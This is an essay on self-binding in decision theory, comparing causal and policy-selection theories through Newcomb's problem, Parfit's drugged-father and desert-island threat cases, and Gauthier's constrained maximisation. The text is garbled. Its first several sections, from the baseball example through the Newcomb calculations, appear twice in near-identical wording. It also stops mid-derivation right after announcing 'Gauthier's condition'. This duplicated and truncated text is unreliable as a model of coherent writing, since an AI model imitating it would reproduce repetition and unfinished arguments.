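# Self-binding and temporary irrationality: how causal and policy-selection theories judge them

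## The question: rating single acts or whole policies

Self-binding means arranging now what one will do later, usually because one expects to choose badly, or to be easy to exploit, when the time comes. For example, a woman keeps sleeping through her morning exercise, so she makes a rule that she may watch baseball in the evening only if she got up on time. The rule gets her out of bed for weeks, but then one morning she stays in bed. Leaving the television off that evening will not bring back the missed exercise. Her exercise programme also ends that day, so an exception tonight cannot weaken the rule tomorrow. She was sensible to adopt the rule, and it would not have worked if she had expected to ignore it. Is she also sensible to keep it tonight?

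The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), describes a scheme much like hers and reports that it could work when he tried it. He notes that it depends on the sleeper believing that he himself will later have the fortitude to impose the penalty. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims, argue over a more general puzzle, which is whether an act is rational whenever it is rational to make oneself into a person who will do it.

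On causal decision theory, it does not follow. An act is rational on that theory if its expected effects are the best available given what the agent now believes, and keeping the television off tonight would no longer do any good. On a policy-selection theory, an act is rational if it belongs to the policy that is best overall, even when the act itself now makes the agent worse off. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation she might face. If the best policy available to the woman included going without baseball after a lazy morning, she should go without it.

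### Expected utility and the causal rule

Both camps use expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has had fun instead; failing is worth −8 after studying and −2 after fun. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She would be wrong to reason that fun is better whether she passes or fails, and therefore better overall, because that ignores how studying raises her chance of passing.

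Causal decision theorists build exactly this influence into the probabilities. Their rule is to choose the act *a* that maximises

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \text{ would result if } a \text{ were done}) \times u(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes and *u(o)* is the utility of each. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces the rule in this form to Robert Stalnaker and to Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981). It has a known weakness. It presupposes a definite fact about what would result from each act, and for a coin that nobody tosses there may be no such fact. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a bet that returns $1 on heads. If it is neither true that one would lose $99 nor true that one would lose $100, both outcomes get probability zero, and a ridiculous bet scores the same as declining it. David Lewis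 repaired this by having the agent spread her confidence over hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on her act, where a hypothesis may give only the chances of an outcome. For cases like the one below, the repaired and unrepaired versions agree.

A causal theory rates each act now open to the agent using only her utilities and her present beliefs about what the act would bring about. This limit matters for self-binding. How she came to be in her situation makes no difference except through those beliefs. It also makes no difference that a person known to act otherwise might never have ended up there.

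A policy-selection theorist compares whole policies rather than single acts. She asks how well an agent with each policy would fare across all the situations that might arise, including those that never do, and then does what the best policy prescribes for the situation she is in. The clearest case is updateless decision theory, in which the agent follows the policy that looks best given her beliefs before she made any observation. In functional decision theory, a close relative developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted.

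### Newcomb's problem

The simplest case in which the two approaches disagree is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent stands before two boxes and may take either box B alone or both boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice, and such forecasts have been right 99% of the time. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has since gone away. The agent knows all this and, for simplicity, values only the money.

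| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *q* be the agent's probability that box B is full. She can't now change what is in the box, so the causal rule uses the same *q* for both acts. Taking only box B has an expected utility of *q* × 1,000,000, and taking both boxes has an expected utility of *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever the value of *q* and however accurate the predictor is.

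We can also compare policies from a time before the predictor has examined the agent, assuming she is 99% accurate about both one-boxers and two-boxers. Someone with a policy of taking one box can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone with a policy of taking both can expect 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. If the predictor's accuracy is *p*, the one-box policy has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000 − *p* × 1,000,000, which is true for any accuracy above 50.05%.

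The theories behind these two calculations disagree about what an agent should do when she is standing in front of the boxes and has not bound herself. They agree on the arithmetic and on whether to prepare. Before the prediction, if she could bind herself to take one box, a causal decision theorist would advise her to do it, since binding then would cause the predictor to fill the box. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a causal agent would readily accept the offer.

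The best argument for taking both boxes is an old one that *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* repeats. I think it explains better than any other argument why so many philosophers accept the causal verdict.

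## The question: rating single acts or whole policies

Self-binding means arranging now what one will do later, usually because one expects to choose badly, or to be easy to exploit, when the time comes. Suppose a woman who keeps sleeping through her morning exercise decides that she may watch baseball in the evening only if she got up on time. The rule gets her out of bed for weeks, but then one morning she stays in bed. Skipping baseball that evening would not make up for the missed exercise. Her exercise programme also ends that day, so making an exception cannot weaken the rule in future. She was sensible to adopt the rule, and it would not have worked if she had expected to ignore it, but is she sensible to keep it that evening?

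The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980), describes a scheme much like hers and reports that he tried it and found it could work. He notes that it depends on the sleeper believing he will later have the fortitude to impose the penalty on himself. Decision theorists, who study how an agent should choose given her beliefs and aims, argue over a more general question. If it is rational to make oneself into a person who will do a certain thing, does it follow that doing it is rational?

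On causal decision theory, the rational act is the one with the best expected effects, given what the agent now believes. Keeping the television off tonight has no good effects left, so keeping it off is not rational. On a policy-selection theory, an act is rational if it belongs to the best overall policy, even when the act itself now makes the agent worse off. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation she might face. If the best policy open to the woman included going without baseball after a lazy morning, she should go without it.

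### Expected utility and the causal rule

Both camps rely on expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a student wonders whether to study for an exam or have fun instead. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she had fun; failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she had fun. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study. She would be wrong to reason that fun is better whether she passes or fails, and so better overall, because that ignores how studying raises her chance of passing.

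Causal decision theorists build exactly this influence into the probabilities. Their rule is to choose the act *a* that maximises

$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \text{ would result if } a \text{ were done}) \times u(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes and *u(o)* is the utility of each. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, credits the rule in this form to Robert Stalnaker and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. It has a known weakness. It presupposes a definite fact about what would result from each act, and for a coin that nobody tosses there may be no such fact. Gallow imagines paying $100 for a $1 bet on heads. If it is neither true that one would lose $99 nor true that one would lose $100, both outcomes get probability zero, and a ridiculous bet scores the same as declining it. David Lewis's version avoids this. His agent spreads her confidence over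 hypotheses about how the things she cares about depend on her act, and a hypothesis may give only the chances of an outcome. In cases like Newcomb's problem, below, the two versions agree.

Causal decision theory rates the acts now open to an agent using only her present beliefs about what each would cause and her utilities. This restriction matters for self-binding because how she came to be in her situation affects the ratings only through those beliefs. It makes no difference that a person known to act otherwise might never have ended up in that situation.

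A policy-selection theorist compares whole policies rather than single acts. She considers how well an agent with each policy would fare across all the situations that might arise, including those that turn out not to, and then does what the best policy prescribes for the situation she is in. Updateless decision theory is the clearest case: the agent follows the policy that looks best given the beliefs she had before observing anything. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is closely related. Its agent chooses as if she were fixing the output of her decision procedure both in her own head and in the head of anyone who predicts her.

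### Newcomb's problem

The simplest case in which the two approaches disagree is a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents it as follows. An agent may take either box B alone or both box A and box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. The predictor has since gone away. The agent knows all this and, for simplicity, values only the money.

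| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let *q* be the agent's probability that box B is full. Nothing she does now can change its contents, so the causal rule uses the same *q* for both acts. Taking only box B has an expected utility of *q* × 1,000,000, and taking both has an expected utility of *q* × 1,000,000 + 1,000. Taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is, so the predictor's record does not affect the comparison.

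We can also compare policies from a time before the predictor has examined the agent. If the predictor is 99% accurate about either kind of person, someone with a policy of taking one box can expect 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone with a policy of taking both can expect 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000. More generally, if her accuracy is *p*, the one-box policy is better whenever *p* × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,001,000 − *p* × 1,000,000, which means any accuracy above 50.05%.

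The two camps agree about binding in advance. A causal decision theorist would advise the agent to bind herself to take one box if she could do so before the prediction, since that would raise the chance that the predictor fills the box. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves expect a causal agent to accept such an offer eagerly. The camps disagree about what the agent should do if she reaches the boxes without having bound herself.

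Those who would take both boxes have an argument that needs no probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent can follow the advice without seeing the signal, or even without having such a friend. Those who would take one box point to the earlier players. Nearly everyone who took one box left with a million, while nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand, and the agent can join whichever group she likes.

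Evidential decision theory, which weighs an act's outcomes by how probable they are given that the agent does it, also favours taking one box here. But it differs from the policy-based rival to causal theory. As Schwarz notes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, evidential theory favours taking both boxes when both are transparent, while the argument from policies still favours taking one.

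### Four ways of settling later conduct

Schelling did the most to make self-binding a systematic subject. He had spent much of his career on bargaining and arms control, and he saw managing a wayward later self as much like dealing with another person. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), he points to earlier work by the economist Robert Strotz, the psychologist George Ainslie and the philosopher Jon Elster. His examples fall into four kinds, and the puzzle about the later act is harder for some than for others.

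An agent can remove options. For example, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast, and a dieter has her jaws wired shut. Schelling also invents a starker case. A man faces five minutes of intense pain, followed by 25 more unless he hits a button. If he hits it, the whole thing starts again the next day, and it ends for good only when he has endured a full 30 minutes. Schelling expects that the man would disconnect the button if he could, and would thank a friend who did it for him. Disconnecting the button leaves no later choice to assess.

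She can instead change her incentives. Some people tell their families they have given up tobacco, so that a relapse brings shame, and others take a drug that makes alcohol nauseating. The later self still chooses, but her payoffs have changed. If the penalty is large enough, even the causal rule favours abstaining, and nobody would dispute that abstaining is rational.

The difficulty begins when an agent alters her own mind or character. Schelling mentions alcohol taken for courage and surgery that permanently alters a person's motives. Hypnosis and the slow training of a habit also belong here, though in 1980 Schelling set the building of character aside as a separate subject. Another example is the robber case that Derek Parfit made famous, in which a father takes a drug that makes him irrational and so immune to a robber's threats. The drug leaves the father's options and their payoffs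 unchanged but alters how he responds to them, and he may now do things that serve none of his aims.

Last, she can merely resolve to do something and rely on the resolution. Schelling points out that she can't enforce it legally, because a contract needs a second party, and a person who promises something to herself can release herself whenever she likes. New Year's resolutions sometimes work, and he suspects this is partly because they raise the stakes, as a person who fails in January has spoilt the year and damaged her confidence. To that extent, a resolution changes her incentives. Without those side effects, she can do otherwise, would gain by doing otherwise, and has only her earlier decision to hold her to the plan.

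Philosophers use "binding" for only some of these, which causes confusion. In the strict sense, binding settles what an agent will do, so her later self no longer decides. Schwarz compares the bound agent to an automaton because she may end up taking one box but decides nothing at that moment. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, separates two senses of the word. In the first, an agent who can bind herself has an extra option, an act available now that leads to the same outcome as carrying out a plan would. In the second, she has no extra option, only the willpower to follow through on whatever she plans.

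Meacham argues that willpower of this sort is no use to an agent who always conforms to standard decision theory. If her plan agrees with the theory at every step, she would have carried it out anyway. If it departs from the theory at some step, she must then either drop the plan or stop conforming to the theory. So a causal decision theorist can welcome binding as an extra act and still deny that a mere intention gives anyone a reason to carry out a plan that would leave them worse off.

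Self-binding problems also differ in whether the agent's preferences change, which Schelling's domestic examples can hide. He defines the problem of self-command by a change in preference. In the morning I want not to smoke tonight, but tonight I will want to, and one may wonder which self has the better claim to be obeyed. In Newcomb's problem, the agent wants money both before and after the prediction, and she has no weakness of will. Her problem arises because someone else responds to what she is going to do. Schelling recognized this kind of problem too, observing that by restricting my own freedom of choice "I gain influence over the choices of others". Newcomb's problem is harder for a theory of rationality because nobody can explain the conflict away as a change in what the agent wants.

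### Three questions about one agent

Much of the argument over these cases goes wrong because people confuse three questions. Is it rational to acquire the state, whether by drug, habit or resolve? Is it rational to act on the state once one has it? And which kind of agent does best?

Whether to acquire a disposition, a standing tendency to act in a certain way, and whether to act on it can have different answers. Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a causal theorist who thinks it is rational to acquire a disposition to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but not to act on it. The disposition is worth having because the predictor rewards it, while the later act has its own effects and is judged by them. The theorist can also admit that an agent who takes both boxes failed to prepare sensibly, and still hold that taking both is rational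 given her current circumstances, including her bad preparation.

Schmied's blog post *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* proposes that causal theorists study which choices are rational and policy theorists study which commitments are worth making. This division would remove most of the dispute, but it does not fit how Yudkowsky and Soares present functional decision theory. They present it as a principle for choosing acts, and they hold that their agent does not need to bind herself beforehand because taking one box is the right thing to do when she faces the boxes.

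They rely heavily on the question of which agent does best, measured by the average utility each can expect. Lewis gives the causal theorist's traditional reply in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, which is that those who took both boxes never had a million to choose, because the predictor had reserved the riches for the irrational. Even the factual question of who does best depends on how much an agent's theory influences the prediction. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) contains a formula for comparing agents by the theory they hold. With Newcomb's payoffs, an agent whose theory favours taking both boxes gains a sure $1,000, but her expected loss is $1,000,000 times the amount by which holding that theory raises the probability that the predictor expects her to take both. She comes out behind if that increase exceeds 0.1 percentage points, and $1,000 ahead if her theory has no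 influence on the prediction.

The ranking also depends on which predictors are around. Schwarz describes a demon who offers the same two boxes but fills the opaque one only for people who would have taken both in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes from this demon. Those committed to taking one box in the original problem get $1,000, and the others get $1,001,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is more far-fetched than the original one. One of his readers objected that people often reward trustworthiness and hardly ever reward its absence. That may well be true of our world, but it isn't a claim about what rationality requires.

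## Parfit: rational to take the drug, irrational to act on it

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) argues that it can be rational for a person to put himself into a state and irrational for him to act on it. His two main cases are the robber case, in which the father takes the drug, and a case in which a clear-headed man sticks to a disposition that he had good reason to acquire, although it is about to kill him. Parfit returned to both cases in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) to answer David Gauthier, who holds that acts are rational when they follow from useful dispositions.

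### The robber case

A man breaks into a house and hears the father calling the police, who cannot arrive for at least fifteen minutes. The man orders the father to open the safe holding his gold. Unless the man gets the gold within five minutes, he will start shooting the children, one by one.

Both of the father's obvious responses are bad. If he hands over the gold, the family can still tell the police the make and number of the robber's car, so the robber has a reason to kill them all. If he refuses, the robber may well shoot one child to show that he is serious about the others. But the father remembers reading Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, and he has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational. He drinks some before the robber can stop him. Soon he is reeling about the room. "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them," he says. When the robber tortures him, he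 cries out that it is agony and asks for more.

Threats and torture work by giving a person a reason to comply. This father no longer responds to such reasons, so the robber can only flee. The robber also has less reason to kill anyone, because he doubts that a man in this state would record his license plate number. The father may harm himself or his children before the police arrive, but he has no gun, and Parfit considers this risk small.

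The story has no figures, so the ones below are illustrative. Suppose the gold is worth 100, the killing of the family is a loss of 10,000, and the father does 50 worth of damage while drugged.

| | Certain loss | Risk of losing 10,000 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give in | 100 | 20% | −100 − 0.20 × 10,000 = −2,100 |
| Take the drug | 50 | 2% | −50 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −250 |

Taking the drug is better than giving in by 1,850, and it would still be better if the figures changed a lot. With the damage held at 50, the risk after taking the drug would have to reach 20.5% before giving in became equally good. Refusing while sober loses no gold and does no damage, so it would be better than taking the drug if it carried less than a 2.5% risk of the same loss, but in the story that risk is great.

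Causal decision theory therefore implies that the father should take the drug, and Parfit thinks any plausible theory of rationality would imply the same. A policy-selection theorist can agree, because a policy of refusing robbers deters only those who know about it. This robber cannot judge a sober man's character, but he can see when a man is raving.

In the later essay, Parfit has the father, after taking the drug, beat his children because he loves them and burn his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier objected that such acts do some good, since they convince the robber that threats are useless. If that were so, the causal rule would approve of them too. Suppose the risk stays at 20% until the robber sees the father do something crazy, and then falls to 2%. Burning the manuscripts loses him 50 but reduces the expected loss by 0.18 × 10,000 = 1,800, so a sane man would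 burn them if that was enough to convince the robber.

Parfit removes the complication by changing the story. The robber now sees the father take the drug and knows that it causes temporary madness, so he needs no further convincing. The risk is 2% whether or not the father burns anything. His expected utility is −50 − 200 = −250 if he burns the manuscripts and −200 if he doesn't. Burning them is therefore worse by 50 under the causal rule, although it favored taking the drug a few minutes earlier. The two verdicts are consistent because the father faced different alternatives at the two times. When he was deciding whether to take the drug, he could not have its protection without the damage it would cause.

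He would have done even better to fake the madness and spare the manuscripts. To rule this out, Parfit supposes that the robber would see through any pretence, perhaps because the drug produces a characteristic look in the eyes. One reader of the blog post *Rational Irrationality* (2005) objected that the robber loses nothing by shooting the children anyway, and asked why an irrational man would not open the safe.

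The first doubt is that the robber may kill for pleasure, in which case the drug does not lower the risk and the father has no reason to take it. The second is that the drug might lead the father to open the safe, since a man who burns his manuscripts because he wants to keep them might open his safe because he wants it shut. But the drug need not guarantee that the safe stays shut. It only has to stop threats from making the father more likely to open it, because then the robber gains nothing by making them or carrying them out. The father does have to be unpredictable, because if he reliably did the opposite of whatever served his aims, a clever robber could steer him as easily as he could steer a sane man.

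Parfit uses the case to argue against the principle that if it is rational to give oneself a motive and would be irrational to get rid of it, then acting on that motive cannot be irrational. While the robber is in the house, the father would be irrational to cure himself, even if he had an antidote. The principle therefore implies that he isn't irrational when he burns his manuscripts in order to lose them. Parfit finds this unbelievable, so he rejects the principle. He calls the father's condition "rational irrationality".

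The drugged father still has beliefs and aims and acts on them, though perversely, so he does more than the automaton to which Schwarz compared the bound agent. Someone might still object that a man out of his mind does not really act, and people disagree about how much agency a drug like this leaves, so the case would be a poor foundation on its own. Parfit also gives an example without a drug, in which Kate, a writer, cares above all about making her books as good as possible. She often works until she collapses with exhaustion and is depressed for a while afterwards. She believes that only happiness makes a life go well, and she knows that she would be happier if she worked less and wrote slightly worse books. But to always stop before she collapsed, she would have to care much less about her books, and then she would find the work boring and be even less happy.

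Kate is sensible to keep her desire, but by her own standard she acts irrationally each time it drives her to overwork. She overworks voluntarily and with a clear head. Her defence is that the act is irrational but she is not, because she would be irrational to give up the motive behind it. Parfit therefore gives separate verdicts on the act and the person, and he needs both for the second of his main cases.

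### The fatal threat case

A man and a woman share a desert island, and both are transparent, meaning each can read the other's dispositions with certainty. The woman makes herself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out her threats, even when doing so is worse for both her and her victim. She has a bomb that could blow up the island, and by regularly threatening to explode it she forces the man to work as her slave. He cannot free himself by killing her, because the bomb goes off unless she regularly dials a secret number. She leaves his life just worth living, so he does better to obey each threat.

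He can escape by making himself a threat-ignorer, someone who ignores every threat whatever the consequences for him. She will see the change, and since she does not want to blow herself up for nothing, she will have no reason to threaten him again. There is a small risk that she will threaten him anyway. Suppose, again only for illustration, that his death is a loss of 10,000, a life of slavery is a loss of 6,000, and the risk is 1%. Staying as he is means a loss of 6,000, while changing has an expected loss of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. He makes the change and she stops threatening him.

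Then they both have bad luck. She forgets for a moment that he is now disposed to ignore threats, notices a coconut he has just picked, and repeats her usual threat to blow them both up unless he hands it over. He knows that she will do it, but he ignores the threat, and she kills them both.

In the 1984 version, the man has also made himself believe that it is always rational to ignore threats. Parfit allows that a man acting on a belief he was rational to acquire may not be irrational, but he insists that the refusal is irrational, because it is disastrous for the man and better for no one. The case therefore counts against another principle, that an act must be rational if it is rational to make oneself believe that it is. The later version leaves out the change of belief, and Parfit still judges the refusal irrational.

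Ignoring the threat is also irrational under the causal rule. Once she has made the threat, refusing loses him 10,000, while handing over the coconut loses him at most 6,000, if she sees that he has yielded and enslaves him again. His good reasons for becoming a threat-ignorer do not affect this comparison.

People who think the man should act on his disposition might say that this one has turned out to be a mistake, so even someone who generally honours useful dispositions can abandon it. Parfit therefore supposes that the man would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps by obeying a fatal order. Becoming one has made his life go better on the whole, even counting the death it is about to bring. But he has already had those extra years, and giving up the coconut would not take them away. Parfit sees no reason why he should die now by acting on the disposition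 just because it once saved him.

They might also say that death is hardly worse than going back to slavery, so he loses little by refusing. The second detail is that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The man will soon be free if he gives up one coconut, but he will die if he refuses. He also has no further use for the disposition, so it would be rational for him to try to get rid of it. Parfit finds it hard to see how acting on it could be rational when keeping it is not.

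The man would not have protected himself by resolving to ignore threats except when ignoring them would be disastrous. Every threat the woman makes is a threat of disaster, and she would have seen the exception and gone on threatening him. Parfit stipulates that no other disposition would have served the man as well as ignoring all threats.

The father's madness is still protecting him when he burns his manuscripts, so nobody can dismiss the burning as the product of a state that is no longer useful. The threat-ignorer's disposition no longer does him any good, but he is sane and understands exactly what he is doing. A critic who blames the drug for the verdict on the father therefore still has to explain the verdict on the threat-ignorer.

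### Why the self-interest theory survives

Parfit presents this as a test of the self-interest theory, which says that each person has most reason to do whatever would be best for himself, and that in risky cases it is rational to do what brings the greatest expected benefit. The theory gives the same verdicts as causal decision theory in the cases above. It still applies to the father who loves his children, because his love makes their fate part of how well his own life goes.

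Following the theory act by act can leave a person worse off. Suppose a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight. A stranger stops, and the man promises him a large reward for a ride home, which he can pay only when they get there. The man never does anything he believes will be worse for him, so he knows that he will not pay once he is home. He also cannot lie convincingly, so the stranger does not believe him, and the man spends the night in the desert. He would have done better as someone who keeps his promises even when doing so is worse for him.

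Parfit denies that this apparent self-defeat is an objection to the self-interest theory. The theory implies that the most rational disposition is never to do what one believes will be worse for oneself, but it does not require anyone to have that disposition. It gives each person one aim, that his life go as well as possible, and being rational is not a further aim. If the stranded man could have made himself trustworthy, then under the theory he should have done so, and he is in trouble because he didn't. Parfit compares this to a doctor advising a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the doctor is not to blame.

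Oddly, this defence implies that some people cannot do everything the theory calls rational. The father acts irrationally if he leaves the bottle alone, because he fails to protect his family, but if he drinks, he will act irrationally while the drug lasts. According to the theory, taking the drug is clearly far better, even after counting the pointless damage he will do, so he should take it and accept that some irrational acts will follow. Parfit thinks he and Gauthier agree that people should acquire the most useful dispositions and disagree only about whether acting on them is rational.

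### "Ought" and "can"

Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", so that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. This principle causes trouble for Parfit's verdicts on single acts. Suppose the threat-ignorer tries to hand over the coconut but cannot bring himself to do it. If he could not have acted otherwise, it seems wrong to say that he should have.

Parfit answers that an act is impossible, in the relevant sense, only if the agent would have been unable to do it whatever his desires and dispositions had been. The threat-ignorer can hand over his coconut in this sense, because only his own disposition stops him. The argument for reading "can" this way appeals to determinism about the mind, the view that our desires and dispositions always cause our acts. If that view is true, nobody could ever have acted differently given the desires and dispositions they had. If this made other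 acts impossible in the relevant sense, determinists would have to conclude that nobody ever acts irrationally or wrongly, and they can reasonably reject that conclusion. Parfit does not claim that this sense of "can" is enough for free will, which may need a stronger one.

Parfit grants that the strength of a disposition may still exempt the threat-ignorer from certain kinds of criticism, but denies that it could make his refusal rational. That seems right for him and for Kate. It is less plausible for the father, but the same test applies. If the drug had paralysed him, he could not have done anything by choice, including leaving his manuscripts alone. Since it changed only how he responds to his aims, he could still have spared them.

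A harder version of the objection is that the father cannot do everything that is rational on the self-interest theory, because he cannot both take the drug and avoid acting irrationally afterwards. In 1984, Parfit conceded that this combination is impossible even in his own sense of the word, because no set of dispositions would make it possible. He replied that this is no defect, since on any plausible theory the father would be irrational to refuse the drug and will act irrationally if he takes it. In 2001, he answered instead that the combination is only causally impossible and that "ought" does not require causal possibility. The earlier answer looks safer, because the combination fails his own test of possibility. Conceding this does little harm to his position, since the theory still implies which available course is best.

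### A theory that tells people to escape from it

Readers who accept every step so far may still feel that something has gone wrong. A theory of rationality is supposed to help people choose well, but this one implies that the father should stop being rational because that will help him. It can also imply that people should stop believing the theory itself. Parfit imagines a world of transparent people who could become trustworthy only by coming to believe that it is rational to keep their promises even when doing so is worse for them. According to the self-interest theory, this belief is false, but they should acquire it anyway. They might have to hire hypnotists, who would also have to make them forget the treatment, because nobody can keep a belief while remembering that she acquired it only for its benefits.

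Parfit calls a theory self-effacing if it implies that everyone should believe some other theory, and he denies that this shows it to be false. A man with a fatal illness might pay a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. He may be better off with the belief, but he is still dying. Similarly, people may be better off believing that it is rational to keep costly promises, but this is no evidence that the belief is true. The self-interest theory also doesn't fail by its own standard, because people who change their beliefs as it recommends have better lives, which is the aim it sets. Parfit admits that it would be natural to want a simpler truth, in which the best theory implied that people should believe it, but he sees no reason to assume that the truth is like that.

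A related objection is that if rationality is only a means to a better life, nobody has much reason to care about being rational. Parfit replies that a man clinging to a rock to save his life is also using a mere means, yet it matters a great deal whether he holds on.

These replies defend the self-interest theory against the charge that it undermines itself. They work less well against someone who thinks a theory of rational choice must be usable at the moment of choice. The stranded man can't use the self-interest theory to get home unless he has already found some way to change himself, and he may have no hypnotist. A policy-selection theorist can tell him to be a person who pays, and to pay when he gets home. But by the same reasoning, if ignoring every threat was the best policy for the man on the island, she must call it rational for him to keep the coconut and let the bomb go off,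 even though the rescuers are already on the beach.

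## Gauthier: acts inherit their rationality from dispositions

On David Gauthier's view, the man stranded in Parfit's desert should be someone who keeps his promises, and once he is home he should pay the stranger, although by then paying can only make him worse off. Gauthier shares the self-interest theory's aim, that one's life go as well as possible, but applies it to dispositions. A disposition is rational if having it gives a person the best expected life, and an act is rational if it results from such a disposition. He argues for this most fully in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). As MacIntosh explains in *Two Gauthiers?*, the book tries to justify moral behaviour towards similarly disposed people from instrumental rationality alone, assuming only that people should do what serves their ends.

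### Why others shut out a straightforward maximiser

*Rational Intention, Rational Action* (Mintoff 1993) illustrates Gauthier's starting point with two armed people who live without a government. Each must decide whether to give up using force against the other. Each does better by staying armed whatever the other does, because weapons let her exploit a disarmed neighbor and defend herself against an armed one. Yet both would prefer peace to the standoff that results. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives one person's payoffs, where *u''* is less than 1 but more than *u'*, and cooperating means disarming.

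| | The other cooperates | The other does not |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | *u''* | 0 |
| She does not | 1 | *u'* |

An agreement to disarm does not help if each side then does whatever is best for itself, because each gains by breaking it. Thomas Hobbes, whose *Leviathan* Gauthier takes as his starting point, wanted a sovereign to enforce such agreements. Gauthier wants to show that rational people could keep them without one.

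Gauthier compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser always does what has the best expected result for her, so she keeps an agreement only if keeping it is her best act. A constrained maximiser is willing to do her part if she expects others to do theirs. In Mintoff's simplified version of the book's definition, she cooperates if and only if she expects more from cooperating, given how likely she thinks the other person is to cooperate, than she would get if nobody cooperated. The full definition also requires the arrangement to be close to what Gauthier's theory of fair bargaining would recommend, but in a case this simple any sensible theory would recommend that both cooperate.

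A constrained maximiser decides whether to cooperate without considering whether cheating would give her more. If *u''* is 2/3 and *u'* is 1/3, she cooperates whenever she thinks the other person is more than 50% likely to cooperate, even though cheating would always give her an expected 1/3 more. But when she expects others to cheat, she behaves like a straightforward maximiser.

Suppose everyone is transparent. Others can see that a straightforward maximiser will cheat, so nobody cooperates with her and she gets *u'* from every encounter. A constrained maximiser also gets *u'* from straightforward maximisers, but she gets *u''* from other constrained maximisers. If half the population is constrained, a constrained maximiser can expect 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2, while a straightforward maximiser can expect only 1/3. The constrained maximiser does better if there is anyone else like her.

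The best case for Gauthier's view is that other people see how a straightforward maximiser chooses and so offer her worse options. She never picks the worse of two options, but choosing more carefully among those she is offered cannot help her, because people exclude her for what she is disposed to do. If the purpose of being rational is to make her life go well, it seems odd to call her way of choosing rational when another way would serve that purpose better. Gauthier concludes that we should assess dispositions first and judge acts accordingly. If a person's dispositions to choose are rational, he writes, then "surely her choices are also rational".

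### When constraint pays for translucent people

Gauthier claims only that real people are translucent, not transparent. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained*, sets out the calculation from the essay in which Gauthier also presented this argument. Let *r* be the share of people who are constrained maximisers. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let *q* be the chance that, when a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward one, she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser and he recognises that she is one, so that she cooperates and he exploits her.

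Anyone can expect at least *u'* from encounters in which nobody cooperates or cheats. A constrained maximiser gains *u''* − *u'* on top of this when she cooperates with another, and loses *u'* when someone exploits her. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − *u'* when he exploits someone. Their expected utilities are therefore

$$EU(\text{constrained}) = u' + rp(u'' - u') - (1-r)q\,u'$$

$$EU(\text{straightforward}) = u' + rq(1 - u')$$

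Constraint pays if the upper figure is larger. Subtracting *u'* from both and dividing by *rq*(*u''* − *u'*) gives Gauthier's condition:

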